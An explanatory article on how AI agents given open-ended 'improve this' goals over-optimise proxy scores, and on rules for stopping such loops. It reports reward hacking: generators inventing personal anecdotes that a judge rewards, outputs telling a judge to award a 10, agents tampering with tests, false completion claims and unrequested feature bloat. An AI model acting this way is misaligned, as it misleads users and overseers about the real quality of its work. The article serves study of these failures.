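# Open-ended improvement goals in AI agents: proxy over-optimisation and rules for when to stop

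## Goals without an end, proxies and the parts of an improvement loop

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that gives it a task and some tools, such as a file editor or a search engine. The model acts, the program returns the result, and the cycle repeats until something ends it. Many tasks have a recognisable end. For example, "Make this test pass" is finished when the test passes. "Make this essay better" has no such end, because the same instruction applies to each improved version.

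A goal with a finished state divides possible outputs into those that meet it and those that do not, while a comparative goal only ranks them. There may be a best possible essay, but an instruction to improve an essay gives the agent no way to recognise it. The agent therefore has to get both a way to tell whether a revision is an improvement and a condition for stopping from elsewhere. The distinction is less clear in practice. For example, a programmer who asks for a passing test usually wants working software, and a passing test is only partial evidence that the software works.

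### One round of the loop

Suppose an agent has a draft report and an instruction to improve it, and a second model scores each version from 1 to 10. The part that writes and revises is called the generator, and the part that scores is called the evaluator. The evaluator here is a model acting as judge, but it could also be a test suite or a person. In each round, the evaluator reads the current version and returns a score, usually with comments. The generator then receives the draft, score and comments in its context (the text a model reads when it answers) and writes a new version. A stop rule determines whether another round follows. The whole cycle is called an improvement loop.

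In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) built a loop very similar to this one. A generator edited college application essays, and a judge graded each version from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall grade and suggested changes. The same model filled both roles under different instructions, and each loop ran for five rounds. The researchers also paid people to grade the essays by the same rubric, but kept those grades out of the loop. The human grades, which an ordinary user of such a loop would not have, approximate true quality, meaning how good the output is by the standard the user cares about.

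Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, represents true quality as a function that takes a task and an output and returns several numbers, for instance for correctness, novelty and cost, which a further rule combines into one. Nobody can compute this function in practice, so the loop uses a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for true quality. Akhbari calls the difference between the two the proxy-quality gap. Because the gains that developers report depend on how closely the score matches quality, Akhbari also treats the evaluator as part of the system rather than as outside infrastructure, so two loops with the same generator but different evaluators count as different systems.

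For loops in which the evaluator only accepts or rejects, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, set out one round formally. Version *k* is in truth either good (*y* = 1) or bad (*y* = 0). The evaluator votes on it several times, and from the number of acceptances and the history so far the program either commits the version, which ends the loop, or sends it back for repair. Nobody observes *y* while the system is in use. Four probabilities describe how such a loop can go right or wrong:

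| Name | Symbol | Probability that |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | ρ₀ | the evaluator accepts a bad version |
| False rejection rate | ρ₁ | the evaluator rejects a good version |
| Repair rate | α | one revision makes a bad version good |
| Damage rate | β | one revision makes a good version bad |

Wu and colleagues approximate the four rates as constant over a short stretch of the loop, though the same judge may err more on one report than on another. The errors can also compound. For example, if reports need a score of 8 to be accepted, the judge might give a sound report a 6 (a false rejection). The generator then rewrites it and turns a hedged finding into a false one (damage), and the judge gives this worse version a 9 (a false acceptance).

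### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that an evaluator compresses many qualities into one number or verdict. Outputs that differ only in what the number leaves out get the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may both receive full marks. An automatic checker of final answers ignores how the model reached them. A model judge replaces the user's standard with another model's approximation of it, which has blind spots. If the judge of the report cannot open the sources, an invented citation may score as well as a real one.

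An error in the score does harm only when it favours some versions over others and a process finds those versions. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest harmless case, a proxy that equals true quality plus a constant. A judge that adds two points to every report still ranks them correctly, so an agent that follows its scores still chooses the better versions.

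Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy so far that further gains in it bring no gain, or a loss, in true quality. Wahi's operational sign of a loss is that the average proxy reward rises from one step to the next while the average true reward falls. Reward hacking means raising the proxy by exploiting its errors, without delivering the quality it stands for. Some writers reserve the term for cases in which true quality falls. In a production system that Wahi describes, one change to a prompt raised the rate at which a judge approved the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had introduced vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Over-optimisation can also occur without an exploit, for example when the drafts have become equally good and the loop is only selecting those the judge overrates by chance.

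Researchers first studied reward hacking in training, where a learning algorithm adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In-context reward hacking happens while the model is in use, through feedback in its context, and the weights don't change. Pan and colleagues observed this in their essay loop.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The general pattern behind these failures is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure, combines several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, though they concede that their categories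 do not match what Goodhart originally discussed. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the same four with everyday examples in *Embedded Agency*.

The regressional form requires only noise in the metric. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the metric is the goal plus a random error, so a very high score is evidence of both high quality and a lucky error. In the report example, the agent returns the best-scoring of twenty drafts, and part of that score is the judge's error in the draft's favour. If true quality and error both follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the error averages zero, then half of any draft's lead over the average score is expected to be luck: where the average is 6, a draft that scores 9 has an expected quality of 7.5. The agent should still pick the 9, because in this model a higher score means higher expected quality. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of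 a coach who picks basketball players on height alone and finds that they play less well than their height suggested. A statistician can correct the overestimate by shrinking high scores towards the average, provided that the assumptions about the spread are right.

In the causal form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example that fits the report almost exactly. Longer answers may tend to be better because a well-informed writer has more to say, and a scoring model then learns to reward length. When the agent pads the report, the score goes up, but the reader learns nothing more. This form also includes tampering with the measurement, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades without teaching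 them anything more.

Extremal failure occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which anyone has checked the proxy. If the judge has learned that reports with thirty sources tend to beat reports with five, the loop may keep adding sources until there are three hundred and nobody can follow the argument. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. A simple estimate may leave out terms that matter only at the extremes, or the relationship between proxy and goal may change past some point, as with a wind gauge that reads too low above its design speed. A test under weak optimisation may show no sign of the problem.

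In the adversarial form, an agent has different goals from the person who relies on the metric. For example, a generator trained to get high scores adds a line to the report telling the judge to award a 10. The generator need not have planned this. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a search through a large enough space of options is bound to include some that work as adversarial strategies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not study this form in 2022, on the grounds that the models in its experiments were too weak for it. That reason is weaker now, as the 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues lists manipulating judges and rewriting tests among the typical patterns of reward hacking.

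According to Demski and Garrabrant, the four forms tend to appear as optimisation increases, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, if the judge scores each draft five times and the program takes the average, random error shrinks, but padding that raises all five scores still raises the average by as much as before.

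### Weights, selection and text

The same judge can steer the report in three places, which Wahi calls weights, selection and text. With weights, a developer trains the generator on the judge's scores, so that it writes differently on every later task. With selection, the developer leaves the generator unchanged, has it write, say, twenty drafts and returns the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n. With text, the feedback goes into what the model reads. Wahi uses "text" only for lasting material, such as standing instructions, examples or stored memory, and treats revision within one conversation separately. The distinction matters because a misleading rule in a shared prompt can affect every later report, while a misleading passage that survives one loop spoils only one. Here "text" also covers revision within a conversation.

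Selection and revision also go wrong differently. Selection returns one of the generator's drafts unchanged, so it cannot damage the draft. A revision loop, as Wu and colleagues stress, keeps rewriting the same candidate, so it can break what was already right. If the generator wrote its twenty drafts without regard to the score, picking the longest does not add padding to any of them, and the agent's mistake resembles the regressional kind. A generator that sees the judge's comments while revising can add the padding itself. From here on, the main subject is selection among drafts and revision in context, because a running agent has to stop both at some point. Results from training are included where they are relevant to either.

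### How a loop ends

An improvement loop can end because the agent declares itself done, a check passes, or the surrounding program halts it. In the report example, these would be a message from the agent that the report is finished, a score of at least 8, and the end of a fifth round. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) surveyed where the stop signal comes from in seventeen widely used frameworks for building agents. The model emits it in thirteen, the framework's own code computes it in three, and the documentation for the remaining one did not make the source clear. They chose the frameworks to cover the field rather than at random, so the counts cannot be used to estimate proportions for agents in general.

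A model can declare itself done in several ways. Some frameworks look for an agreed phrase in its reply, and others give it a special tool to call when it has finished. A simpler, common rule is to continue the loop as long as the model calls tools and treat any plain-text reply as a decision to stop, whether or not the work is finished. A model can wrongly declare itself done even when the goal has a measurable finish. In one run that Wang, Wang and Wu describe, a customer's connection had to reach 200 Mbps. It measured 27.5 Mbps, but the model still called the function for a completed task.

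When a check passes, the program has evidence from the state of the work or from an evaluator rather than from the agent's own report. Wang, Wang and Wu call a limit on rounds a "backstop, not evidence of task completion", and many frameworks combine such a limit with a declaration by the model that it has finished. A program can also stop the loop when the score stalls or the budget runs out, which Akhbari gives as examples of a stopping policy. When the loop ends, the program must return some version of the work. It can return the latest version or follow a keep-best rule and return the best one found so far, which usually has to mean the best according to the proxy.

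A check can coincide with the goal "make this test pass", but no stopping condition coincides with "make this report better". The agent's declaration that it has finished is an opinion, the score of 8 is a threshold somebody chose, and the five-round limit is a configuration setting. Developers and theorists have responded in four ways. Some keep the loop running and focus on improving the evaluator, for instance by adding a held-out check, an evaluation that the agent neither sees nor optimises during the loop. Some satisfice, which means they set a quality threshold and accept the first version that reaches it instead of searching for the best. Others end the loop at an iteration cap, or use a marginal-gain rule, which stops it when the next round is likely to gain less than it costs. Others limit how strongly the agent optimises, for example by having it choose at random among the better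 drafts instead of always taking the top-scoring one.

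## What happens when an agent is told only to make something better

"Better" compares the output with its current version, so each revision sets a new baseline and the same instruction applies again. The way language models work reinforces this. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *Can LLMs write better code if you keep asking them* that a model keeps no state between prompts and treats each one as a new problem. It receives a copy of the conversation so far, so "write better code" amounts to "here is some code, suggest ways to improve it", and it hardly matters that the same model wrote the code. The tenth request is therefore the same as the first, and there is nearly always something to suggest. A model could notice from the conversation that its recent changes had become trivial, but it hasn't been told to check for this.

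The agent must also decide what "better" means, and additions are the easiest answer. A new paragraph or test is visible progress, whereas a deletion is safe only if nothing else depends on the deleted part. Santagata and De Nobili (2024), in *More is More*, gave three models a soup recipe and asked for any changes needed to improve it. When the recipe had five ingredients, the models proposed only additions in at least 99.9% of answers. That is weak evidence of a bias, since a soup of broth, carrots, peas, garlic and seasoning might well need something more. The longer recipes give stronger evidence, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet still proposed only additions in 93.2% of answers when there were 30 ingredients. With 50, it usually removed some ingredients and added others.

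However, the tendency depends on the task. When Santagata and De Nobili asked models to improve their own summaries of a text, GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened them 98.4% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 59.2%, while the smaller Mistral 7B more often lengthened them. One plausible reason is that summaries are supposed to be short, whereas "improve this soup" comes with no such standard. The experiment tested 2024 models on single questions, not in a loop.

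### Four rounds of "write better code"

In January 2025 the data scientist Max Woolf tested this kind of instruction on a small programming task. He asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a Python program that takes a million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000, finds those whose digits add up to 30, and returns the difference between the largest and the smallest. The first program was correct and took 657 milliseconds on his laptop. Woolf then replied "write better code" four times. He timed every version but did not give the model the timings. In the table, the times for rounds 1 to 3 are calculated from the speed-ups he reported.

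| Round | Run time | Speed-up over first version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 657 ms | – | Simple and correct |
| 1 | about 240 ms | 2.7 times | Works out all digit sums in advance, using arithmetic instead of text conversion |
| 2 | about 130 ms | 5.1 times | Splits the work into parallel parts; crashed until Woolf repaired it |
| 3 | about 160 ms | 4.1 times | Adds more structure and returns to the slower text conversion |
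| 4 | about 6 ms | 100 times | Compiles the numerical code so that it runs much faster |

Speed improved, but not steadily. After the third round Woolf thought he had reached diminishing returns, but the next reply produced a program about 24 times faster than the previous one. Someone who stopped at the first disappointing round would have missed most of the gain.

The fourth version also added what the model described as enterprise-level features, which Woolf had not asked for: logging for a monitoring system, code to shut the program down cleanly if someone killed it, and a formatted table of timing results. A company running a large service might want all of these, but they don't help solve a short puzzle. Woolf concluded that "better" had been far too open-ended, because he had wanted only a better algorithm.

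Woolf then repeated the experiment with standing instructions that required fully optimised code, defined precisely what that meant, and ruled out any code the problem didn't need. In each round he told the model that its code was still not fully optimised and that it had been fined $100. The first version was 59 times faster than the original program, and the code stayed much shorter, but the errors were harder to spot. In the first round the model switched to a method of adding digits that works for hexadecimal (base-16) numbers but gives wrong answers for decimal ones. The mistake was still there in the third round, when the program ran 100 times faster than the original after another repair by Woolf. By then the model claimed to have reached the theoretical minimum for the problem. Woolf asked it to correct the digit sums instead, and the corrected program was 95 times faster than the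 original.

A loop that kept the fastest version would therefore have kept a wrong program over a right one. The clearer definition dealt with the unwanted features, but somebody still had to check the answer. The model also missed an obvious improvement in both conversations. A million draws from 100,000 possible values must contain many repeats, yet it never tried removing the duplicates.

### Two hundred rounds on one codebase

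In a much longer run in December 2025, Gricha (2025) had Claude make 200 improvement passes over the code of a working app (*The highest quality codebase*). The prompt gave Claude the role of principal engineer, a senior technical position, and included the sentence "We need to improve the quality of this codebase."

The number of automated tests rose from around 700 to 5,369, but the model neglected some of the most important ones, which operate the app as a user would to confirm that it still works. The code grew from about 20,000 lines to 84,000, by one reader's figures. More than 20,000 lines were general-purpose utilities, some of which an existing library could have replaced. One utility returned its input unchanged. Another was supposed to detect fake access keys by their low variety of characters, and Gricha could not say why the model had written it. At the end, the app still worked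 but had no new features and a few new bugs.

Much of this growth is easy to mistake for quality. More tests usually make software safer, but only if each one can catch a fault that the others miss. One programmer discussing the post on the forum Hacker News complained that coding agents often write tests that create an object of some type and then confirm that it has that type. Thousands of such tests would raise the test count but catch almost no faults.

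Many of the commenters blamed the prompt. One argued that a principal engineer's job includes deciding whether code needs work, and that Gricha had already made that decision by telling the model that the quality needed to improve. The commenter suggested asking the model to inspect the code first and determine whether anything could be done. Another would have let the model report that the code was already optimal. Others doubted that the experiment measured anything specific to AI. Programmers disagree about what a high-quality codebase is, they argued, so 200 contractors working one after another, each starting afresh, might also have changed it in conflicting ways. One commenter defended the utilities, saying that many developers would rather have them than depend on outside code.

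The critics are probably right about the cause, but their objection explains the result without refuting it. The prompt gave the agent a direction but no stopping point, and people often give agents prompts like this. One commenter reported that Claude cleans up a codebase fairly well when told to shrink it, reduce its dependencies and keep the integration tests. These instructions still don't say when to stop, but they discourage growth, and keeping the tests provides a check on the changes.

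Vague prompts may not be the only cause of the bloat. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), coding agents repeatedly extended their own programs, with each addition specified for them. Verbosity still increased in 75.5% of the runs, and the average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that growth was necessary because the programs had to do more, but the duplicated code and sprawling functions suggest that agents accumulate clutter even when each request is clear.

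### Giving the model permission to stop

The Hacker News critics had in effect predicted that a model with the option of stopping would take it. An experiment in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) comes close to testing this. Six models each started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. In every round, the model could draft a new system prompt, try it in test conversations and adopt it. It could also call a tool to declare that no further change would help. In the most relevant condition, the instruction was to create "a better version of yourself", and the model had to decide what "better" meant. Each model had three runs of up to 20 rounds under that instruction.

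The models could declare themselves finished, but only 7 of the 18 runs ended that way. Six of those were by Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never went beyond the second version. GPT-5.1 stopped once, at version 11. Grok-4, Gemini-3 Pro and GPT-4o never stopped, and GPT-4o kept going even when Stroganov extended one of its runs to 101 rounds.

The wording also mattered. With the same tools but no assigned goal, agents ended 15 of 18 runs with a declaration. Grok-4 stopped in all three of its runs without a goal, but in none of the three where it was told to become better.

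The models that carried on changed their prompts in different ways. Grok-4 came closest to only adding text. In one round its only change was to insert "health literacy" into a list, which it justified as "a genuine step forward". GPT-4o kept its prompt at 200 to 300 words but replaced roughly 30% of the distinct words each time, changing "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering". Gemini-3 Pro kept giving itself new identities, from "Strategic Thought Partner" to "Insight Engine". Open-ended goals therefore often lead to longer text, but not always, and a limit on length would not have stopped GPT-4o.

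Stroganov also checked whether the changes had helped. For a sample of revisions, the model answered one of its own test questions twice, once under the old system prompt and once under the new one. The same model, running under the old prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each. A preference counted only if the model chose the same answer when the order was swapped. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available for this test.

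| Model | Runs that ended with a declaration | New version better | Old version better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 of 3 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Grok-4 | 0 of 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

For GPT-4o, the sample ran from the first revision to version 96, and the judge could not reliably tell new from old in any of the 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 did worse because its prompts grew long, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more concrete answers that the older prompts produced. The Claude models' wins came mostly from the first revision, which replaced an empty prompt. They made only six later changes in total, of which two were better, two were worse and two were indistinguishable from the previous version.

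The numbers are small, and each model was judging answers to questions it had written itself. A system prompt is also an odd thing to improve, because no reader is waiting for it. Still, two Claude models stopped within two versions when they had a way to stop, while in Gricha's run Claude filled 200 rounds when the program kept sending it back to work. This suggests that the option to stop may matter, but the tasks differed, and perhaps the model versions did too, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

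### The essay experiment

Woolf and Gricha judged their results by inspection and timing. Pan and colleagues built an essay-editing loop whose own scores can be compared with human grades. They chose essay editing partly because the grading is subjective, so there is always room for another improvement.

They started with 23 essays written by people in 2019 or earlier, which makes help from a language model unlikely. The judge and the generator both received the rubric, along with sample essays and scores to calibrate the grading. In the rubric, depth included the uniqueness of the ideas, and style meant the writer's voice. GPT-3.5 played both roles in one set of loops, and GPT-4 played both in another.

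The researchers also independently varied whether the judge and the generator saw one or three previous rounds, which gives four combinations. Every essay went through all four, so each model produced 92 trajectories, each consisting of an original essay and five revisions.

For the human scores, Pan and colleagues hired 23 native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject, and first tested them on essays of known quality. Three graders scored each essay. No grader saw more than one version from the same trajectory, so none could reward a version for having changed.

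A second model judge helped identify the cause of any disagreement. The judge inside the loop, which the paper calls the online judge, could read previous rounds. The offline judge was the same model with the same rubric, but it saw one essay at a time, as the human graders did, and its scores had no effect on the revisions. If both judges had overrated the essays, the likely cause would have been how the model assessed essays in general, whereas overrating by the online judge alone would point to something about the loop.

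With GPT-3.5, the offline judge's scores stayed close to the human graders' throughout. The online judge scored the original essays much as the human graders did, but gave the revisions far higher marks than they did. By the last round, the human scores had fallen while the online judge's remained high.

On the rubric items for grammar and punctuation, human and online scores both kept rising, so the loop did improve those. On depth, details and style, human scores either levelled off after the first revision or declined in the last few revisions.

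Sharing context mattered more than the amount of context. When GPT-3.5's judge and generator saw the same number of previous rounds, the online and human scores clearly diverged, more so with three rounds than with one. When the two roles saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one role then had more context than when both saw a single round. Pan and colleagues suggest that judge and generator, being the same model, are vulnerable to the same shortcuts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the offline judge was also the same model and did not inflate its scores. The shared conversation must contribute something, though the experiment does not show what.

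GPT-4 did better. Its online judge also gave higher marks than people did, but the human scores rose towards the end instead of falling. More tests are needed to tell whether stronger models avoid the problem more generally.

### What the judge rewarded

Two of the published trajectories illustrate the mechanism. In one, GPT-3.5 edited an essay about a student who learns to lead a choral speaking team. In the third round, the generator returned its second-round essay unchanged, but the judge lowered the marks for details from 9 to 7 and for depth from 9 to 8, and gave feedback to add more detail and reflection. In response, the generator extended the conclusion. By the fifth round, most of the story still matched the second-round version word for word, but it was followed by several sentences about empathy, inclusivity and personal growth, and the original's closing joke about reaching the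 top three was gone.

So the judge could find fault with a text it had just praised. Some of the two-point drop was presumably chance, since the models sampled their answers with some randomness. But a judge whose task includes suggesting improvements will usually suggest some, and a generator that treats every suggestion as a defect will keep revising indefinitely.

The GPT-4 example shows a different weakness in the judge, which rewarded invented details. The original essay was a list of general advice about happiness, and the judge asked for personal anecdotes. The generator had no information about the applicant's life, so it invented them. It added a hard semester "during my college years", which is unlikely for someone applying to college, and a quotation from Seneca that the applicant supposedly found at just the right moment. The judge raised the mark for depth from 7 to 9 and praised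 the personal touch. In the next round, the generator invented a best friend, a lawyer named Lisa.

An applicant who submitted that essay would be giving a false account of their life. The rubric had no item for truthfulness, and the human graders saw each version on its own, so they could not know that the anecdotes were new. Their scores are therefore still a proxy, though a better one than the judge's, and GPT-4's rising human scores may overstate how well its loop served the applicant.

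### Later evidence and how far it reaches

The essay experiment dates from 2024 and used models that are several generations old. Nobody appears to have repeated it directly with newer models, but some related results are consistent with it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that found much the same weakness as the prompt change did in Wahi's production system. The optimiser raised a judge's score by wrapping every explanation in a fixed preamble of favoured keywords that added no content.

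*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a similar split during training, which changes the model's weights. The researchers rewarded a model when its answers to school mathematics problems passed its own judgement. In one run, the pass rate rose from 65.2% to 81.3%, while the share of correct answers went from 24.2% to 23.4%. Pass rates rose in three of the five runs and fell slightly in the other two.

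Repeated revision can also make answers worse when the agent has no score to optimise. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B became gradually less accurate as it refined its own answers, while majority voting over independent attempts became steadily more accurate as the number of attempts grew. The paper attributes the decline to errors in earlier drafts, which lead the model to make the same mistakes in later ones. GPT-OSS-20B was among the models most prone to this, so the size of its decline is not typical. Still, the result shows that falling quality in a revision loop is not by itself a sign of reward hacking.

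In the loops run by Woolf, Gricha, and Pan and colleagues, a person decided when to stop, after four, 200 and five rounds respectively, regardless of the state of the work. The loops made Woolf's program much faster and the essays more grammatical. The qualities that suffered tended to be ones that can't be judged without knowing what the work was for, such as whether the digit sums were right, whether the app still worked for its users, or whether the anecdotes had happened. In each case, somebody outside the loop had to notice the problem. The cases don't suggest a common stopping point, since human graders saw little gain in most essay qualities after the first revision, while Woolf's largest gain came in the last round.

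The two programming experiments show that these things happen, but not how often. Both used Claude, neither author reported repeating a run with the same set-up, and people are more likely to write up a strange result than a dull one. The essay study has proper controls, but it covers only one kind of writing and two old models from one company. Stroganov's runs are the best reason to be cautious about stating a general rule, because six models with the same tools and the same instruction ranged from stopping almost at once to not stopping in 101 rounds.

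## The case for continuing and improving the check

The simplest argument for long loops is that progress can be uneven, as it was in Woolf's experiment, so stopping after one disappointing round may miss the largest gain. Advocates add that a failed round does little harm, because the agent can try again, and that it helps show what needs fixing. Anthropic's *Ralph Wiggum Plugin*, the guide to a looping tool for programmers, lists "Persistence Wins" and "Failures Are Data" among its principles.

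On this view, a bad result after many rounds means that the check was inadequate, not that the loop ran too long. Geoffrey Huntley, in *don't waste your back pressure*, uses "back pressure" for the automatic feedback, such as failing tests, that tells an agent its work is wrong. He thinks that providing it is now the engineer's main job. In a podcast interview, *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, he discusses an agent that might delete a database, and proposes withholding the credentials it would need, adding tests and logging every change to the data. Each safeguard also protects later rounds, so the agent can work for longer without supervision.

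### The Ralph Wiggum loop

Huntley worked out his own loop in early 2025 and published it that July. He named it Ralph, after the character in *The Simpsons*, because it is "kind of dumb", lovable and never gives up. *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex Horthy, 2026) reproduces the original, which is a single line of Bash, a language for running programs from a terminal. The line passes a file called PROMPT.md to a coding agent, waits for the agent to exit and then repeats this, with no condition for stopping.

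Suppose a programmer wants a to-do app and has written specifications and a list of tasks. One round then goes roughly as follows, in an outline close to the one that Osmani gives in *Self-Improving Coding Agents*:

1. The agent starts with an empty context and reads the prompt, which is the same every time, and the specifications.
2. It picks one unfinished task from the list, such as the login page.
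3. It writes the code and runs the tests.
4. If the tests pass, it commits the code, which means saving it to the project's history.
5. It marks the task as done and exits. The Bash line starts a new agent.

The new agent has no memory of the login page. Its only information comes from the files, which contain the code, the history and the updated list.

Huntley starts afresh because models get worse as their context fills up, which he says is noticeable once it is 60 or 70% full. When no room is left, many agent programs replace the conversation with a summary. If the summary omits the specifications, the agent starts making things up. Restarting avoids both problems, but the agent has to reread the specifications every time, and Huntley calls the method "incredibly inefficient". He accepts the waste because he estimates that running such a loop with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $10.42 an hour.

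Earlier mistakes survive an empty context, however, because the faulty code is still in the files and each new agent reads it. *Contextual Drag* attributed the falling accuracy of repeatedly revised answers to the same kind of carry-over. Without tests that catch the faults, a new agent may build on them.

The essay *the coming loop* distinguishes this outer loop, which keeps the task going after the model would have declared itself done, from the tool-calling loop inside every coding agent. Huntley's version limits how much the agent does in each round but not the number of rounds. BoundaryML (2025), in notes on the technique, recommends the same approach: "Don't convince the model to work longer; bound the work instead." The notes also advise against using the loop where feedback is weak or a person must review every step.

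### When the tests pass but the result is wrong

Horthy's own trials show how much an agent's results depend on the standard it works towards. In August 2025 he wrote half a page about a productivity tool he wanted, had one loop turn it into specifications and had another build the tool from them. He barely read the specifications and did not read the code. The result was poor, though the second loop may have followed the specifications faithfully. When he went back to them, he found them "way off base".

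That month he also tried a loop on some messy code that an engineer had complained about. He spent about an hour writing a document of coding standards, half of it with the engineer, and then told the agent to make the code match the document. After six hours the agent claimed to have finished. The team's feedback was mostly positive, but they never adopted the changes because these soon conflicted with other people's work.

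Like Gricha's 200 rounds, this trial began with a wish for better code, but Horthy had turned the wish into a written standard that an agent could compare with the code. That supports Huntley's view that the check matters most, but the standard also makes it possible for the work to end. Horthy responded to the conflicts by doing less at a time. He now runs such a loop once a night because he would rather wake up to one small improvement than to fifty.

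Horthy recalls that at a meetup in June 2025, Huntley used the term "overbaking" for what happens when Ralph runs for too long and produces bizarre features, such as support for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption meant to withstand future quantum computers. Ordinary tests are a poor defence against this because an unwanted feature may work perfectly and pass every test, including those the agent wrote for it.

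An advocate could reply that the check should also reject anything the specifications don't mention. This would probably prevent much of the overbaking. But the work would then be finished once the program met the specifications, so improving the check in this way also removes much of the reason for an endless loop.

Someone also has to notice a failure before anyone can write a check for it. In *everything is a ralph loop*, Huntley compares software to clay that he can throw back on the potter's wheel when something isn't right, and he tells readers to watch the loop to learn from it. He says in the podcast that he doesn't review his agents' code, so he relies on automatic feedback from the running software to find faults. That feedback may expose a crash, but it is less likely to show that software which runs smoothly is doing the wrong job.

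AI Engineer (2026) summarises a 2026 conference debate in which Huntley and his partner defended loops backed by discipline, infrastructure and tests. Their opponents accepted unattended loops for mechanical work with clear specifications and good tests, but mainly objected to letting the loop decide whether it had built the right thing.

### The Claude Code plugin

In December 2025 Anthropic released a plugin that brings the technique to Claude Code, its coding agent. The user gives it a task, a completion phrase such as "DONE" and, optionally, a maximum number of rounds (there is no limit by default). When Claude tries to end the session, a script called a stop hook runs. It searches the session record for the completion phrase and, if the phrase is missing, sends Claude the original prompt again, as osisdie explains in *深入解析 Claude Code 的 Ralph Loop Stop Hook*. According to Anthropic's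 *Ralph Loop* page, this continues until Claude outputs the phrase or reaches the limit.

Because all this happens in one session, the conversation grows with each round. Wojcik (2026), in *I mostly stopped using Ralph*, objects that in the seventh round Claude's context still contains the third, including its bad decisions. Horthy thinks the plugin misses the point of Ralph, which for him was to divide the work among independent contexts, not to run forever.

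The script also checks only whether Claude has written the phrase, not whether the task is complete, so the plugin relies on Claude's honesty. Under the plugin's instructions, Claude must not write the phrase until it is "GENUINELY TRUE", even if Claude believes it is stuck or the task is impossible.

*Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It* complains, partly out of concern for the model's welfare, that these instructions can trap an agent in a request that nobody could satisfy. When the post's author asked Claude Opus 4.5 to review the plugins for welfare concerns, it called the wording a "weaponization of its commitment to honesty". An answer to such a leading question is weak evidence that the model suffers, but the practical objection does not depend on it. Given an impossible task and no limit on rounds, an agent that obeys the instructions can never leave the loop, while one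 that lies can leave at once. The script accepts only one exact phrase, so the agent cannot exit by reporting that it is blocked.

Anthropic's guide addresses part of this problem. It recommends always setting a maximum number of rounds and telling Claude what to do if it gets stuck, for example to write down after 15 rounds what is preventing progress. It gives "Build a todo API and make it good" as an example of a bad prompt. It also says the plugin is unsuitable for tasks that have unclear success criteria or need human judgement, which excludes most requests simply to make something better.

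### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a loop with a much clearer measure of improvement. In this loop, an agent tries to improve a program that trains a language model. After each training run, the evaluation code calculates validation bits per byte, which is roughly how many bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text it did not see in training. Lower is better. The figure does not depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, so the agent can change the vocabulary and still make a fair comparison (techntrek, 2026).

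The project has three main files. One prepares the data and contains the evaluation, another holds the user's instructions, and the third, about 630 lines long, defines the model and how it learns. The agent may edit only the third. According to Data Science Dojo, in each round the agent reads the instructions and the code, makes a change, trains the model for five minutes and checks the score. If the score has improved, the agent commits the change and builds on it; otherwise it restores the previous version. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, quotes Karpathy's announcement, in which he describes the agent accumulating commits in this way as it finds better settings.

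Each experiment trains for five minutes, so every version gets the same training time and a bad idea can waste only a few minutes. The search itself has no time limit. The agent "loops forever", as Kang puts it in *AutoResearch Explorer*, until a person stops it. It can run up to 12 experiments an hour, or nearly 100 in an eight-hour night.

Several features make this safer than an endless instruction to improve a codebase. The agent may not edit the code that computes the score, and the score measures something the user wants, which is how well the model predicts text. Writing more tests or utilities does not by itself improve it. A change that fails to improve the score is discarded, whereas the useless utilities in Gricha's run stayed in the code. The agent also edits only one file, which it can read in full before each change. These protections depend on the agent leaving the evaluation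 alone, and agents with access to their tests sometimes tamper with them.

The score is still a proxy. Five-minute runs favour changes that help early in training, so the loop may discard one that would have helped after a day of training. The score also doesn't measure how hard the file has become to read.

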